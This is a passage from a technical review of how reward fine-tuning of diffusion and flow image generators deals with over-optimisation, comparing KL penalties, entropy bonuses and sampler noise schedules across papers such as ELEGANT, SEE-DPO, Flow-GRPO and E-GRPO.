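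They also found that updating DDPO 100 times per round instead of twice raised the reward faster and made over-optimisation worse. A faster optimiser will therefore look more prone to over-optimisation when methods are compared after the same number of rounds. Plotting one reward against another, as Zhang and colleagues did, largely avoids that problem, but the test relies on the reward models having different flaws. Several of them are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so a generator could exploit a weakness they share and still pass the test.

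In the same test, resetting neurons worked better than adding a KL penalty to TDPO. A result like this depends heavily on how well the researchers tuned the penalty, since the best weight varied so much in Jena and colleagues' experiments.

Of the two explanations, the mismatch between a step-by-step process and a single final score has held up better. It fits McAllister and colleagues' later point that many updates work against the reward when every step receives the same score. The dormant-neuron explanation is based on resets in one five-layer critic. But Zhang and colleagues also tried a critic with leaky ReLU units, which pass on a small signal where ordinary ReLU units output zero. This critic should have almost no dormant neurons to provide the regularisation, yet it did even better when evaluated with PickScore.

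## 2024: two meanings of entropy regularisation

In 2024 several researchers tried to prevent over-optimisation in diffusion models with "entropy regularisation". Some used the phrase for a KL penalty on divergence from the pre-trained model, others for a true entropy bonus, which does not depend on the pre-trained model. The two can push a generator in opposite directions, so an experiment with one is poor evidence about the other.

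### One formula with two reference points

The shared name comes from reinforcement learning. In their tutorial, Uehara and colleagues call a problem entropy-regularised if its objective subtracts the KL divergence from a reference policy. A uniform reference, which makes every action equally probable, encourages exploration in a system that learns by trial and error. When a system can learn only from old data, a reference close to existing behaviour limits how far it departs from that behaviour.

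With a uniform reference over n possible outputs, the KL divergence is

KL(p‖uniform) = log n − H(p)

Penalising it is therefore the same as adding an entropy bonus. A KL penalty towards the pre-trained generator contains the same entropy term and one more:

KL(p‖p_ref) = −H(p) − Σ p(x)·log p_ref(x)

The second term is large when the generator often makes pictures that the reference model would rarely make. An entropy bonus alone omits this term.

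The choice of reference matters a great deal for images. Nearly every possible grid of pixels looks like television static, so samples from a uniform reference are almost all static, while samples from the pre-trained model are mostly recognisable pictures.

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) considered both in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*. They noted that a uniform reference would be enough to keep samples varied, but chose the pre-trained model because a learned reward is accurate only near its training data. Their method is called ELEGANT, a loose acronym for "fine-tuning double entropy regularized control". Both of its "entropies" are KL divergences from the pre-trained model, one for the denoising steps and the other for the noise from which each picture starts.

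### Why the starting noise matters

The formula for the best penalised policy, p*, assumes that training can produce any distribution of finished images. Most methods change only the denoising steps and always draw the starting noise from the same Gaussian, so the best policy they can reach generally differs from p*.

Let z be the starting noise, and let p_ref(x|z) be the probability that the pre-trained sampler turns z into the picture x. If training can change only what happens after z, the best result for each z is

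p(x|z) = p_ref(x|z)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z(z)

where Z(z) is the average of exp(r/β) over the pictures that the pre-trained sampler makes from z. The target p* has one normalising constant for all pictures, but this formula has a separate one for each starting noise. A starting noise that leads only to poor pictures therefore keeps its full share of the output. To reach p*, the sampler has to draw each z in proportion to its old probability multiplied by Z(z).

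Suppose there are two equally likely starting noises. The first always leads to a plain picture with reward 0. The second leads to a plain picture half the time and to a better one, with reward 1, the other half. The pre-trained model makes the better picture 25% of the time. Under p* with β = 1, that share would be 48%. Training the steps alone raises it to only 37%, because half of all runs still start from the first noise, which can't produce the better picture. If the sampler also learns to pick the second noise 65% of the time, the share reaches 48%.

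The problem is worst when the starting noise fully determines the picture, as it does in a flow model's usual deterministic sampler. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) points out that penalised training then has no effect, because each starting noise can produce only one picture, which leaves no alternatives to re-weight.

ELEGANT handles this in three stages:

- It runs the pre-trained model many times and trains a network to predict the final reward from the starting noise. In theory the network should predict β·log Z(z), but the exponentials become numerically unstable when β is small, so the researchers recommend predicting the reward itself.
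- It trains a second diffusion process, which runs before the main one and produces promising starting noise. A single Gaussian with a learned mean would be simpler, but it would fit badly if good pictures came from several separate regions of noise.
- It trains the main denoising process from these new starting points, following the gradient of the reward back through the sampler with a KL penalty at every step.

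Domingo-Enrich and colleagues found a simpler solution, which is to add so much noise early in sampling that the finished picture no longer depends on where the process started. Z(z) is then the same for every z, and the ordinary Gaussian start is correct. They prove that only one noise schedule, which they call memoryless, does this. For a flow model that mixes images and noise along a straight line, with t = 1 for pure noise, the squared noise level is 2t/(1 − t).

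*Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) notes that this schedule is infinite at t = 1, so programmers have to cap it near the start and take smaller steps there. Another advantage of the memoryless schedule, according to *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026), is that after training with it, a developer can sample the target distribution with any other schedule, including the deterministic one. A model trained with a different schedule has to be sampled with that same schedule.

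### What ELEGANT achieved

The most informative test used eight-letter DNA sequences. The true reward was each sequence's measured binding to human transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off. Uehara and colleagues trained a reward model on half the measurements, optimised a diffusion model against it, then checked the generated sequences against the true values.

| Method | Proxy reward | True reward |
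|---|---|---|
| Reward gradient, no KL penalty | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Same, with gradients through a random part of the sampler | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Same, training only the last fifth of the sampler | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Guidance (a classifier steers the unchanged model) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 0.987 | 0.84 |
| ELEGANT | 0.989 | 0.88 |

Without a penalty, the model produced the same sequence every time. The penalised methods scored about 0.01 lower on the proxy reward and 0.08 to 0.12 higher on the true reward. This is clear evidence that the unpenalised model over-optimised and that the KL penalty helped over runs of this length, though the comparison did not include an unpenalised run that was stopped early.

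ELEGANT lost some of the variety. In another experiment on the same task, with a smaller penalty, the average difference between two generated sequences fell from 5.3 letters to 2.5. With PPO and a KL penalty, the reward was the same, 0.98, and the average difference fell to 2.2 letters. On a fluorescent protein, ELEGANT again had the best reward of the methods compared and kept slightly more variety than the others.

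For images, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the names of 50 common animals, with the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward. Training that followed the reward gradient without a penalty reached a score of 8.80, with a KL divergence of 6.03 from the pre-trained model. ELEGANT reached 8.62 with a divergence of 0.34. Without the penalty, the pictures had stopped making sense by the tenth epoch, when the score was about 7.

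PPO with a KL penalty reached only 5.98, but this is weak evidence about the penalty because the model had barely changed, with a divergence of just 0.03. PPO is slower than following the reward gradient, and every method in this comparison was limited to the same 12,800 scored images. The researchers also reported no measure of image variety, only examples and the KL divergence.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the learned starting noise. The version without a KL penalty also lacks the learned start, and the PPO comparison changes the training algorithm. The mathematics shows that a model with a fixed start doesn't reach the target distribution, but it is unknown how much of ELEGANT's advantage came from learning the start.

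### Tang's version and other divergences

Tang (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control*, gave ELEGANT's theory a more rigorous treatment. The pre-trained sampler moves an image along in tiny steps, each with some random noise of size σ. Fine-tuning adds a push u to each step and can replace the usual starting distribution ν_ref with another one, ν. The objective is then

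E[ r(x) − (β/2)·∫ |u/σ|² dt ] − β·KL(ν‖ν_ref)

The integral adds up the squared pushes, measured relative to the noise. It is the continuous-time form of the squared distance between step means that *DPOK* and Flow-GRPO penalise. The last term penalises changes to the starting distribution. Tang shows that a developer can first find the best pushes from every starting point, which gives each point a value v(z), and then choose the starting distribution in proportion to ν_ref(z)·exp(v(z)/β).

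Tang also proves a limit on how far an imperfect solution can be from the target. One part of the limit comes from errors in the push, and the other is the square root of half the KL divergence between the starting distribution used and the best one. Keeping the usual Gaussian start therefore does little harm if every starting noise leads to about equally good pictures.

Tang also proves a less useful result, a bound on the total variation distance between the fine-tuned distribution and the original data. The bound goes to infinity as β goes to zero, which Tang offers as an explanation of reward collapse. But total variation can never exceed one, so a bound above one gives no information. With the non-negative rewards that Tang assumes, the part of the bound that depends on β is also never below one half, even when the penalty is so strong that fine-tuning changes nothing.

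The paper then replaces KL with a general f-divergence, the average of f(p/p_ref) over the reference model's outputs, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(s) = s·log s gives the usual KL divergence, and f(s) = −log s gives the forward KL divergence, KL(p_ref‖p), which swaps the two models. The best policy has the form

p(x) = p_ref(x)·g( (r(x) − λ)/β )

where g is the inverse of the derivative of f, and λ is a number that makes the probabilities add up to one. With the usual KL divergence, λ becomes an ordinary normalising constant. With other divergences it stays inside g, and Tang points out that an earlier paper was wrong to take it out.

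Forward KL divergence should help preserve variety, since it becomes infinite if the trained model completely drops something the reference model produced, but it is much weaker against a rare artefact. In the invented example with pictures A (plain), B (better) and C (an overrated artefact), the usual penalty at β = 1 limits C to 4.7%. Solving the formula above with forward KL at the same β gives 35% A, 28% B and 37% C. Forward KL is an average over what the reference model produces, so it rises steeply as A disappears, but the growth of C from 1% to 37% has little direct effect on it.

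Because λ makes sampling difficult, Tang proposes leaving it out and normalising afterwards. The developer can then keep the ELEGANT procedure and change only the reward. But for forward KL, this shortcut makes each picture's probability proportional to p_ref(x)/r(x), so a picture with a reward of 2 gets half the weight of an equally common picture with a reward of 1. Training would therefore favour the pictures people like least. The paper includes no experiments, which would have quickly revealed this problem.

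### Preference training without a separate reward model

The true entropy bonus entered this literature through direct preference optimisation, or DPO, a method that trains a generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. It uses the same relation between rewards and probabilities as PRDP, the regression method of Deng and colleagues. PRDP fits known differences in reward, while DPO puts the relation into the Bradley-Terry formula to get the probability that a person prefers picture w to picture l:

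P(w preferred to l) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), where m = β·log( p(w)/p_ref(w) ) − β·log( p(l)/p_ref(l) )

DPO adjusts the generator p to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The generator thus acts as its own reward model, and β still controls how strongly moving away from the reference model is penalised.

The probability that a diffusion model produces a given finished picture is impractical to compute, so each version of DPO for images needs an approximation. Shekhar, Singh and Zhang (2024) compare three versions in *SEE-DPO*. Diffusion-DPO adds noise to both pictures in a preference pair and measures how much better the trained model predicts that noise than the reference model does. D3PO treats each denoising step as a choice and assumes that every step towards the preferred picture was better than the matching step towards the other. SPO avoids this assumption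 by training a reward model to judge partly denoised pictures, so each step gets its own preference.

### Adding a true entropy bonus

Shekhar and colleagues found that these methods still over-optimised despite the KL penalty built into DPO. They blamed the pre-trained model, whose pictures they considered too similar to each other to begin with, so that staying close to it could not keep the output varied. Their method, SEE-DPO (self-entropy enhanced DPO), adds an entropy bonus weighted by βγ:

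J(p) = E[r] − β·KL(p‖p_ref) + βγ·H(p)

The KL penalty already contains βH(p), so the total weight on entropy becomes β(1 + γ). Collecting the terms gives

J(p) = −β(1 + γ)·Σ p(x)·log( p(x) / [p_ref(x)^(1/(1+γ))·exp( r(x)/(β(1+γ)) )] )

This has the same form as the objective without the bonus, so the same argument gives the best policy, with Z now standing for a new normalising constant:

p(x) = p_ref(x)^(1/(1+γ))·exp( r(x)/(β(1+γ)) ) / Z

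The reference distribution is now flatter, since raising probabilities to a power below one brings them closer together. The effective penalty has also risen from β to β(1 + γ), which weakens the reward's influence. With γ = 3, a picture that was 10,000 times less likely than another in the reference model counts as only 10 times less likely, and the penalty is four times as strong.

The new optimum is also the old one, p*, raised to the power 1/(1 + γ) and renormalised. At a fixed β, the bonus therefore makes the probabilities more equal but never changes their order. An artefact that was the most probable output without the bonus remains the most probable with it.

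The A/B/C example, with γ = 3, separates the two changes:

| β | γ | Effective penalty | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Mean proxy reward | Mean true value | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.5% | 34% | 64% | 1.63 | −0.30 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1 | 17% | 38% | 44.5% | 1.27 | −0.07 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 45% | 50% | 4.7% | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 38% | 40% | 22% | 0.83 | 0.18 | 1.07 |

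At β = 0.25, where the policy has already over-optimised, the bonus raises the mean true value from −0.30 to −0.07. At β = 1, where the KL penalty was working well, the bonus lowers the true value from 0.46 to 0.18. It also raises the proxy reward from 0.60 to 0.83, so a developer watching the proxy would think the model had improved.

The two rows with an effective penalty of 1 differ only in the reference distribution. Flattening it raises the artefact's share from 4.7% to 44.5%. The improvement at β = 0.25 therefore comes entirely from the stronger penalty, and the flattening cancels most of that penalty's benefit. Raising β from 0.25 to 1 without an entropy bonus would have brought the true value to 0.46.

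This result depends on the rare picture being a bad one. If people liked C as much as its proxy reward implies, the bonus at β = 1 would be an improvement. Shekhar and colleagues illustrate their method with a case of this kind, where the reference model almost never reaches a region of high reward and flattening the reference makes that region easier to reach. The *DPOK* experiments provide a real example of a reference model that tends to produce the wrong picture, since the pre-trained model drew whiskey for the prompt "Four roses". The bonus suits a developer who worries more about the pre-trained model's mistakes than about the reward model's.

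Entropy has another weakness, hidden by the three-way example: it depends on how finely one divides the outputs. Suppose C is 16 distinguishable pictures, each one-sixteenth as likely as C was. With only the KL penalty at β = 1, their combined share is still 4.7%. With an entropy bonus of γ = 3 added, splitting C raises its share from 22% to 69%. The bonus favours outputs that come in many versions, and noisy artefacts come in far more versions than good pictures do.

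### The experiments

Shekhar and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and prompts from the Pick-a-Pic dataset. D3PO and SPO each trained on 4,000 prompts and generated new pictures during training. PickScore chose the better picture for D3PO, and a step-by-step version of PickScore did so for SPO. Both runs could therefore exploit a reward model, even though DPO does not require one. Diffusion-DPO trained on a fixed set of human choices covering 800,000 prompts.

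The researchers tested each method on 500 other prompts, averaging over five random seeds. To measure variety, they compared a picture with ten others for the same prompt. A higher RMSE (root mean square error between pixels) or a lower SSIM (structural similarity) means the pictures differ more.

| Method | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | not given | not given | not given | 0.375 | 0.210 |
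| D3PO | 20.31 | −0.21 | 5.05 | 0.246 | 0.419 |
| D3PO with entropy bonus | 20.59 | 0.00 | 4.85 | 0.305 | 0.318 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 20.79 | 0.14 | 4.71 | 0.374 | 0.241 |
| Diffusion-DPO with entropy bonus | 21.01 | 0.33 | 4.72 | 0.430 | 0.206 |
| SPO | 20.92 | 0.19 | 4.70 | 0.445 | 0.167 |
| SPO with entropy bonus | 21.30 | 0.59 | 4.68 | 0.438 | 0.158 |

PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 and two measures of how well a picture matches its prompt rose for all three methods. These gains are consistent and larger than the variation between seeds. Training did not use ImageReward, so its rise is better evidence of improvement than PickScore's. The aesthetic score fell for D3PO and slightly for SPO.

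Shekhar and colleagues report ImageReward gains of 98.5% for D3PO, 139.5% for Diffusion-DPO and 206.3% for SPO. These percentages are meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary and the starting scores happened to lie near it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, SPO's gain of 0.39 points means that a person would prefer the new picture about 60% of the time. For D3PO and Diffusion-DPO, the figure is about 55%.

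The evidence on variety is weaker. The researchers write that their models improved on every measure of diversity, but SPO's RMSE fell slightly, from 0.445 to 0.438, and they concede in their conclusion that SPO's RMSE and PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio, another pixel-by-pixel comparison) barely changed. D3PO with the bonus was still less varied than the original Stable Diffusion. By RMSE, ordinary Diffusion-DPO had lost no variety, and ordinary SPO was more varied than the original model.

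Noise can also raise pixel measures of variety. Adding different random grain to two copies of one portrait raises the RMSE between them and lowers the SSIM. The researchers' remaining measures, which they call image entropy, describe the range of pixel values within a picture, so a generator that returned the same noisy picture every time would score well on them. Shekhar and colleagues avoided comparing images by their neural network embeddings because the embeddings of pictures for the same prompt tend to cluster together, but that comparison would have been less sensitive to grain.

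Ten people also judged pictures for 300 prompts. The entropy bonus improved the diversity ratings by at least 6% for every method and made little difference to how well pictures matched their prompts. Human ratings are more relevant than pixel differences, but ten raters is a small group. The raters were also asked to consider image quality when judging diversity, so a model with fewer spoiled pictures could score higher without being more varied.

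Without the bonus, D3PO's reward kept rising while its pictures became repetitive and noisy, which is over-optimisation in the usual sense. SPO's reward instead stayed low and the model stopped improving, which is closer to a training failure. Diffusion-DPO showed neither problem, and the researchers suggest that its much larger dataset protected it. The bonus improved scores in all three cases, so it must do more than prevent over-optimisation.

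### Does the gain come from entropy?

*SEE-DPO* adds to the confusion over the word "exploration" by using it in two senses. When it introduces the KL penalty, it calls maximising the reward "exploration" and staying close to the reference model "exploitation", although maximising the reward is normally called exploitation. Elsewhere in the paper, exploration means generating pictures that the reference model rarely makes. Neither sense describes what the bonus in the formula is meant to encourage, which is more randomness in each denoising step.

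The entropy bonus can't make the steps more random, because each step's distribution has a fixed width and therefore constant entropy. Adding a constant to an objective doesn't change what maximises it, so under a policy gradient method the generator would train exactly as it would without the bonus.

SEE-DPO does change the training, because the DPO derivation assumes that the policy can take any shape. Flattening a Gaussian with γ = 3 doubles its width, which the sampler cannot do. What remains is a different loss function. For a single denoising step, the quantity m in the DPO formula becomes

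m = β·[ (1 + γ)·log( p(w)/p(l) ) − log( p_ref(w)/p_ref(l) ) ]

where w and l are now the steps towards the preferred and rejected pictures. In ordinary DPO the factor 1 + γ is absent. With γ = 3, the trained model's own preference counts four times as much as the reference model's. Early in training, each pair therefore has a stronger effect on the weights. But m also reaches a given size with a smaller difference between p(w) and p(l), after which that pair has little further effect. This could explain why the bonus made training both faster and more stable.

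The new loss also weights pairs unequally from the start of training. In ordinary DPO, the trained and reference models start out identical, so m is initially zero for every pair and all pairs count equally. With the bonus, m starts higher for pairs that the pre-trained model already ranks correctly, so these have less influence and pairs it ranks wrongly have more. The gain may well come from this re-weighting of the reference model rather than directly from entropy.

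The experiments don't establish whether SPO benefited from a flatter reference or just from a stronger penalty. Shekhar and colleagues first varied γ with β fixed at 0.1. PickScore was high for every value of γ above 1 and much lower for negative values, where the results resembled the original Stable Diffusion. But increasing γ at a fixed β both flattens the reference and strengthens the effective penalty. They then held γ at 3 and varied β, and PickScore fell steeply as β rose. This is some evidence that SPO didn't just need a stronger penalty, though at γ = 3 the penalty was already four times as strong as the same β would give without the bonus. PickScore is also a poor measure here, because SPO was trained on a version of it.

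The paper lacks two runs that would help explain its gain. One is ordinary SPO with β = 0.4, which has the same effective penalty as the paper's best setting, β = 0.1 and γ = 3. The other is ordinary SPO with β tuned as carefully as the new method's settings. The researchers tuned β and γ for their own method but ran the three existing methods with default settings, so part of the gain could come from the extra tuning.

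The effect of these settings also depends on which loss the code contains. For Diffusion-DPO, the paper gives one version that multiplies the trained model's term by 1 + γ and another that divides the reference model's term by 1 + γ. The researchers correctly say that the two differ only by a constant, but that constant multiplies β, so the second version flattens the reference without strengthening the penalty. In the A/B/C example with β = 0.25 and γ = 3, switching from the first version to the second would raise the artefact's share from 44.5% to 96%.

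Language models are a useful comparison because training can change the entropy of each token. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (Omura, Fujita and Kataoka, 2024) puts a weight α, equivalent to SEE-DPO's 1 + γ, on the entropy term inside the KL penalty. In its tests on Mistral-7B, the measured entropy rose with α, from 0.98 at α = 0.8 to 1.32 at α = 1 and 1.72 at α = 1.2.

Omura and colleagues got their best results with less entropy than ordinary DPO gives. With α at 0.9 or 0.95, the model did better on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and following instructions, although the gain in mathematics was within the reported error. They argue that an ordinary KL penalty can spread a model's probability over the gaps between good answers, and that lowering the entropy helps concentrate that probability on one of them.

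This does not directly contradict SEE-DPO, since most of these tasks have right answers, unlike picture prompts. But Omura and colleagues kept α between 0.8 and 1.2, while SEE-DPO's chosen values of γ, 3 and 5, correspond to much larger α values of 4 and 6. If a language model reached the optimum for α = 4, its output would be like ordinary DPO's at a sampling temperature of 4, which would be mostly nonsense. Stable Diffusion still made good pictures at these settings, as one would expect if the bonus never made its steps more random.

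## 2025: exploration through noise in the sampler

Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 are flow models, whose usual sampler adds no noise after the start. Liu and colleagues point out that this causes two problems for GRPO. First, GRPO uses the probability of each step under the old and new weights, which takes a lot of computation to find for a deterministic sampler. Second, the images for a prompt differ only in their starting noise, which the policy does not control, so there is little to explore.

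### Adding noise without changing the distribution

The deterministic sampler follows an ordinary differential equation, or ODE. In a small step of size Δ from time t towards the finished picture, it computes

x_next = xₜ − v·Δ

where v is the velocity that the network predicts. Flow-GRPO replaces this with a stochastic differential equation, or SDE, which adds random noise along the way.

Noise alone would spread the images out, as ink spreads in water. If pₜ is the probability density of noisy images at time t, noise of strength σ changes it at the rate (σ²/2)·∇²pₜ. This can also be written as (σ²/2)·∇·(pₜ·∇log pₜ), and a steady push of (σ²/2)·∇log pₜ towards more probable images has exactly the opposite effect. Adding the noise and the push together gives

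x_next = xₜ − v·Δ + (σ²/2)·∇log pₜ(xₜ)·Δ + σ·√Δ·ε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise.

The gradient ∇log pₜ, known as the score, can be computed from the velocity without another network. If the clean image x₀ were known, xₜ would be Gaussian with mean (1 − t)·x₀ and standard deviation t, and the gradient would be −x₁/t, where x₁ is the noise in the mixture. Since x₀ is unknown, the sampler uses the network's best estimate of that noise, x̂₁ = xₜ + (1 − t)·v. Flow-GRPO's update rule is then

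x_next = xₜ − v·Δ − (σₜ²/(2t))·x̂₁·Δ + σₜ·√Δ·ε

The third term removes some of the old noise and the fourth adds fresh noise. With a perfect network and infinitely small steps, the images at every t have the same distribution as under the ODE, but one starting noise can lead to many final images. Each step samples from a Gaussian with standard deviation σₜ·√Δ, so its probability is easy to compute.

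Liu and colleagues set σₜ = a·√(t/(1 − t)), which is large early on and fades towards the end. The noise level a is a constant that the developer fixes before training. *Precise* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures progress from noise to picture by the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. For each unit of progress the velocity makes, the score term adds a²/2 units and the fresh noise undoes them. At Flow-GRPO's default of a = 0.7, the score term contributes about a quarter as much progress as the velocity. At a = √2, which gives the memoryless schedule of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, the two contribute equally. The score term relies on the network's predictions, so prediction errors do more damage as a increases.

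### Too little noise and too much

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write legible text at different noise levels, set by a. With a = 0.1, the reward rose slowly. Raising a to 0.7 sped up learning, but raising it further to 1.0 didn't help. With still more noise, image quality fell so far that the reward was zero and training failed. When no image in a group has readable text, they all score zero and GRPO has nothing to learn from.

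They blame the slow learning at a = 0.1 on limited exploration. That is probably part of the reason, but a also affects how GRPO treats a change in the weights. When a step's Gaussian is narrow, a small shift in its mean changes its probability a lot. The KL divergence between two versions of a step is

(Δ/2)·((1 − t)/t)·(a/2 + 1/a)²·‖v − v_ref‖²

Lowering the noise level a from 0.7 to 0.1 makes the KL divergence 32 times as large for the same change in velocity. GRPO's limit on probability ratios therefore takes effect at a much smaller change in velocity, and any KL penalty is 32 times as strong at the same β. Liu and colleagues left out the KL penalty when they compared numbers of sampling steps, but they do not say whether they did so here. To isolate the effect of exploration, they would have had to retune the ratio limit and any KL penalty for each noise level.

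### Noise left in the picture

Flow-GRPO's SDE preserves the distribution only if the steps are small. Liu and colleagues saw no difference between its images and the ODE's at 40 steps, but at the 10 steps they used for training, colours drifted and fine details blurred. They argue that this does little harm because GRPO only compares images with each other.

*Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) traces the problem to the update rule, which leaves more noise in the image than the network expects at that time. Zou and colleagues give an exact formula for the simplest case, a perfect network that has only one image to generate. After a step from t to s, the noise should have strength s, but its actual strength is

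√( (s − σₜ²Δ/(2t))² + σₜ²Δ )

With a = 0.7 and ten equal steps, a step from 0.9 to 0.8 leaves noise of strength 0.87 instead of 0.80. The last step leaves noise of strength 0.08 in an image that should have none, compared with 0.02 with 40 steps. According to *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026), this noise makes rewards less informative, because reward models are mostly trained on clean images.

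Zou and colleagues' sampler, Precise, assumes that the predicted clean image x̂₀ stays constant during a step, whereas Flow-GRPO assumes that the velocity and score do. Fresh noise should affect x̂₀ less, since predicting it is a denoising task. The SDE then has an exact solution:

x_next = (1 − s)·x̂₀ + s·ρ·x̂₁ + s·√(1 − ρ²)·ε, where ρ = ( s(1 − t) / (t(1 − s)) )^(a²/2)

The weight on the old noise is ρ. The squares of the two noise coefficients add up to s², so the total noise level is correct for any step size.

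With this sampler and PickScore as the reward, results were stable for noise levels from 1.0 to 2.0 and got worse at 0.5 and 2.5. Flow-GRPO had gained nothing from noise levels above 0.7. The two experiments used different rewards, so they are not directly comparable, but they suggest that some of the damage from high noise comes from the update rule rather than from exploration.

Precise also raised the proxy rewards faster. In ten-step training on three rewards together, without a KL penalty, it reached a PickScore of 23.75, compared with 23.24 for Flow-GRPO. On measures not used in training, its aesthetic score was higher (6.65 against 6.53), but its ImageReward was slightly lower (1.615 against 1.627). Each result comes from a single training run, and no people judged the images, so the results are better evidence of faster optimisation than of better images.

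### Steps that the reward cannot tell apart

Even with the right total amount of noise, some steps may be poor places to explore. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *E-GRPO*, calculate the entropy of one step of Flow-GRPO's sampler as

h(t) = (d/2)·log( 2πe·a²·(t/(1 − t))·Δ )

where d is how many numbers represent the image. The formula contains no network weights, so the developer alone sets this entropy. Doubling a adds log 2, about 0.69, for each number at every step.

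Entropy is high in the early sampling steps and low in the late ones. When Zhang and colleagues added noise at only one late step, the generated images differed only about as much as copies of one picture with 10% random noise added. The generated images' scores were nearly equal, and GRPO scales such small score differences up to full-sized advantages.

To see which steps were useful, Zhang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on different parts of a 16-step sampler, using only HPS v2.1 as the reward. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

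| Steps used in training | HPS | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.311 | 0.388 | 1.089 |
| First 4 | 0.370 | 0.348 | 1.252 |
| First 8 | 0.391 | 0.355 | 1.324 |
| Last 8 | 0.357 | 0.381 | 1.250 |
| All 16 | 0.366 | 0.359 | 1.169 |

Training on the first eight steps worked better than training on all 16, which supports their view that the late steps mostly add noise to the learning signal. *DenseGRPO* (2026) also finds that one noise level does not suit every step. It estimates a reward for each step and adjusts the noise until good and bad outcomes are better balanced.

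E-GRPO merges several low-entropy steps into one longer, noisier step and runs the rest of the sampler deterministically. All the images in a group start from the same noise and differ only because of this one random step, so GRPO can attribute differences in score to it. The method merges just enough steps to bring the entropy above a set threshold. Merging too many steps lowered HPS, which was 0.337 when Zhang and colleagues always merged six steps, 0.382 when they always merged two, and 0.391 when they used the threshold.

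That 0.391 was the highest HPS of the methods they compared. DanceGRPO, another early adaptation of GRPO to flow models, reached 0.353. But every method trained on HPS alone, including E-GRPO, had a lower CLIP score than the original model. In the table, the last eight steps gave the smallest gain in HPS and the smallest loss in CLIP score. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower CLIP scores to reward hacking. Better exploration helps training find images that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

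Adding the CLIP score as a second reward largely fixed this problem. E-GRPO then scored 0.382 on HPS, 0.401 on CLIP and 1.494 on ImageReward, a metric not used in training. Zhang and colleagues say that their method mitigates reward hacking, but most of the reduction came from the second reward. GranularGRPO, a rival method, did almost as well with the same two rewards, scoring 0.377, 0.400 and 1.490.

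### Exploring with prompts and learned noise

More noise helps only if it leads to pictures worth reinforcing. In *DiffExp*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO on the prompt "a dolphin riding a bike". The model almost never drew a bicycle, so DDPO had no good examples to reinforce and changed the style of the pictures instead.

DiffExp makes such examples more common in two ways. First, it varies the strength of classifier-free guidance, a standard technique in which the network predicts once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. Strong guidance gives better pictures but less variety, so DiffExp keeps it very weak for roughly the first tenth of denoising, when the composition takes shape, then returns to the usual strength. Second, it picks a random word in the prompt, such as "bike", and multiplies that word's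 weight by up to 1.2, so some images emphasise it more.

With DiffExp, both DDPO and AlignProp needed about 20% fewer images to reach the same reward. ImageReward scores also rose when the model was trained on a different reward, which is some evidence that the images really improved. Each of the two techniques helped on its own, but using both worked best. Chae and colleagues used them only in the first three quarters of training and not during evaluation. They did not measure whether the finished model's images were more varied.

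*ExploreNet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses a second network to choose the noise. Flow models work on a compressed version of the image, called the latent. Changing some of the latent's numbers rearranges the whole scene, while changing others affects only details. The second network predicts a separate noise strength for each number at every step. It is rewarded for a wider spread of scores within a group of images. After training, the developer discards this network and uses the generator with its ordinary sampler.

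Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval. Averaged over three runs, the score was 0.566 with ExploreNet and 0.496 with Flow-GRPO. The generator trained with ExploreNet also did better on eight measures that training did not use, which suggests that ExploreNet does not increase the spread of scores merely by ruining some of the images. When three annotators compared images, ExploreNet's won 67% of the time and Flow-GRPO's won 45%, counting ties as half a win.

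ExploreNet uses about twice as much noise variance as Flow-GRPO. To check whether the amount alone explained the gain, Li and colleagues gave Flow-GRPO the same average variance, spread evenly, which is like raising a from 0.7 to about 1.0. GenEval2 fell from 0.498 to 0.437 in a single run. They conclude that the placement of the noise matters more than its amount. This fits the training reward, but the noisier version beat ordinary Flow-GRPO on seven of the eight other measures, including ImageReward, at 1.19 against 1.12. More noise may have slowed the optimisation of GenEval2 without making the pictures worse overall.

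### Switching the noise off

Developers usually train with a noisy sampler but generate the final images with a deterministic one, which is faster and more stable. In *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, Sheng, Zhao and colleagues, including Tang (2025), measured how much this switch lowers the reward, a difference they call the reward gap.

The theory gives small gaps for simple distributions. If the data follow a one-dimensional Gaussian and the reward is −(x − 1)², the gap shrinks towards zero as the noising process gets longer. A more general bound grows in proportion to the sampler's noise, but it assumes that the process pulls neighbouring paths together strongly enough. That may not hold for a real image generator, so the experiments are more informative.

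Sheng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 using DDPO, with ImageReward as the reward. They describe the sampler's noise by η, which is 0 for a deterministic sampler and 1 for the standard noisy diffusion sampler. After 200 training steps at η = 1.2, ImageReward had risen from 0.32 to 1.03 with noisy sampling and to 0.92 with deterministic sampling, so most of the improvement remained without the noise. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two final scores means people would prefer the noisy sampler's image about 53% of the time.

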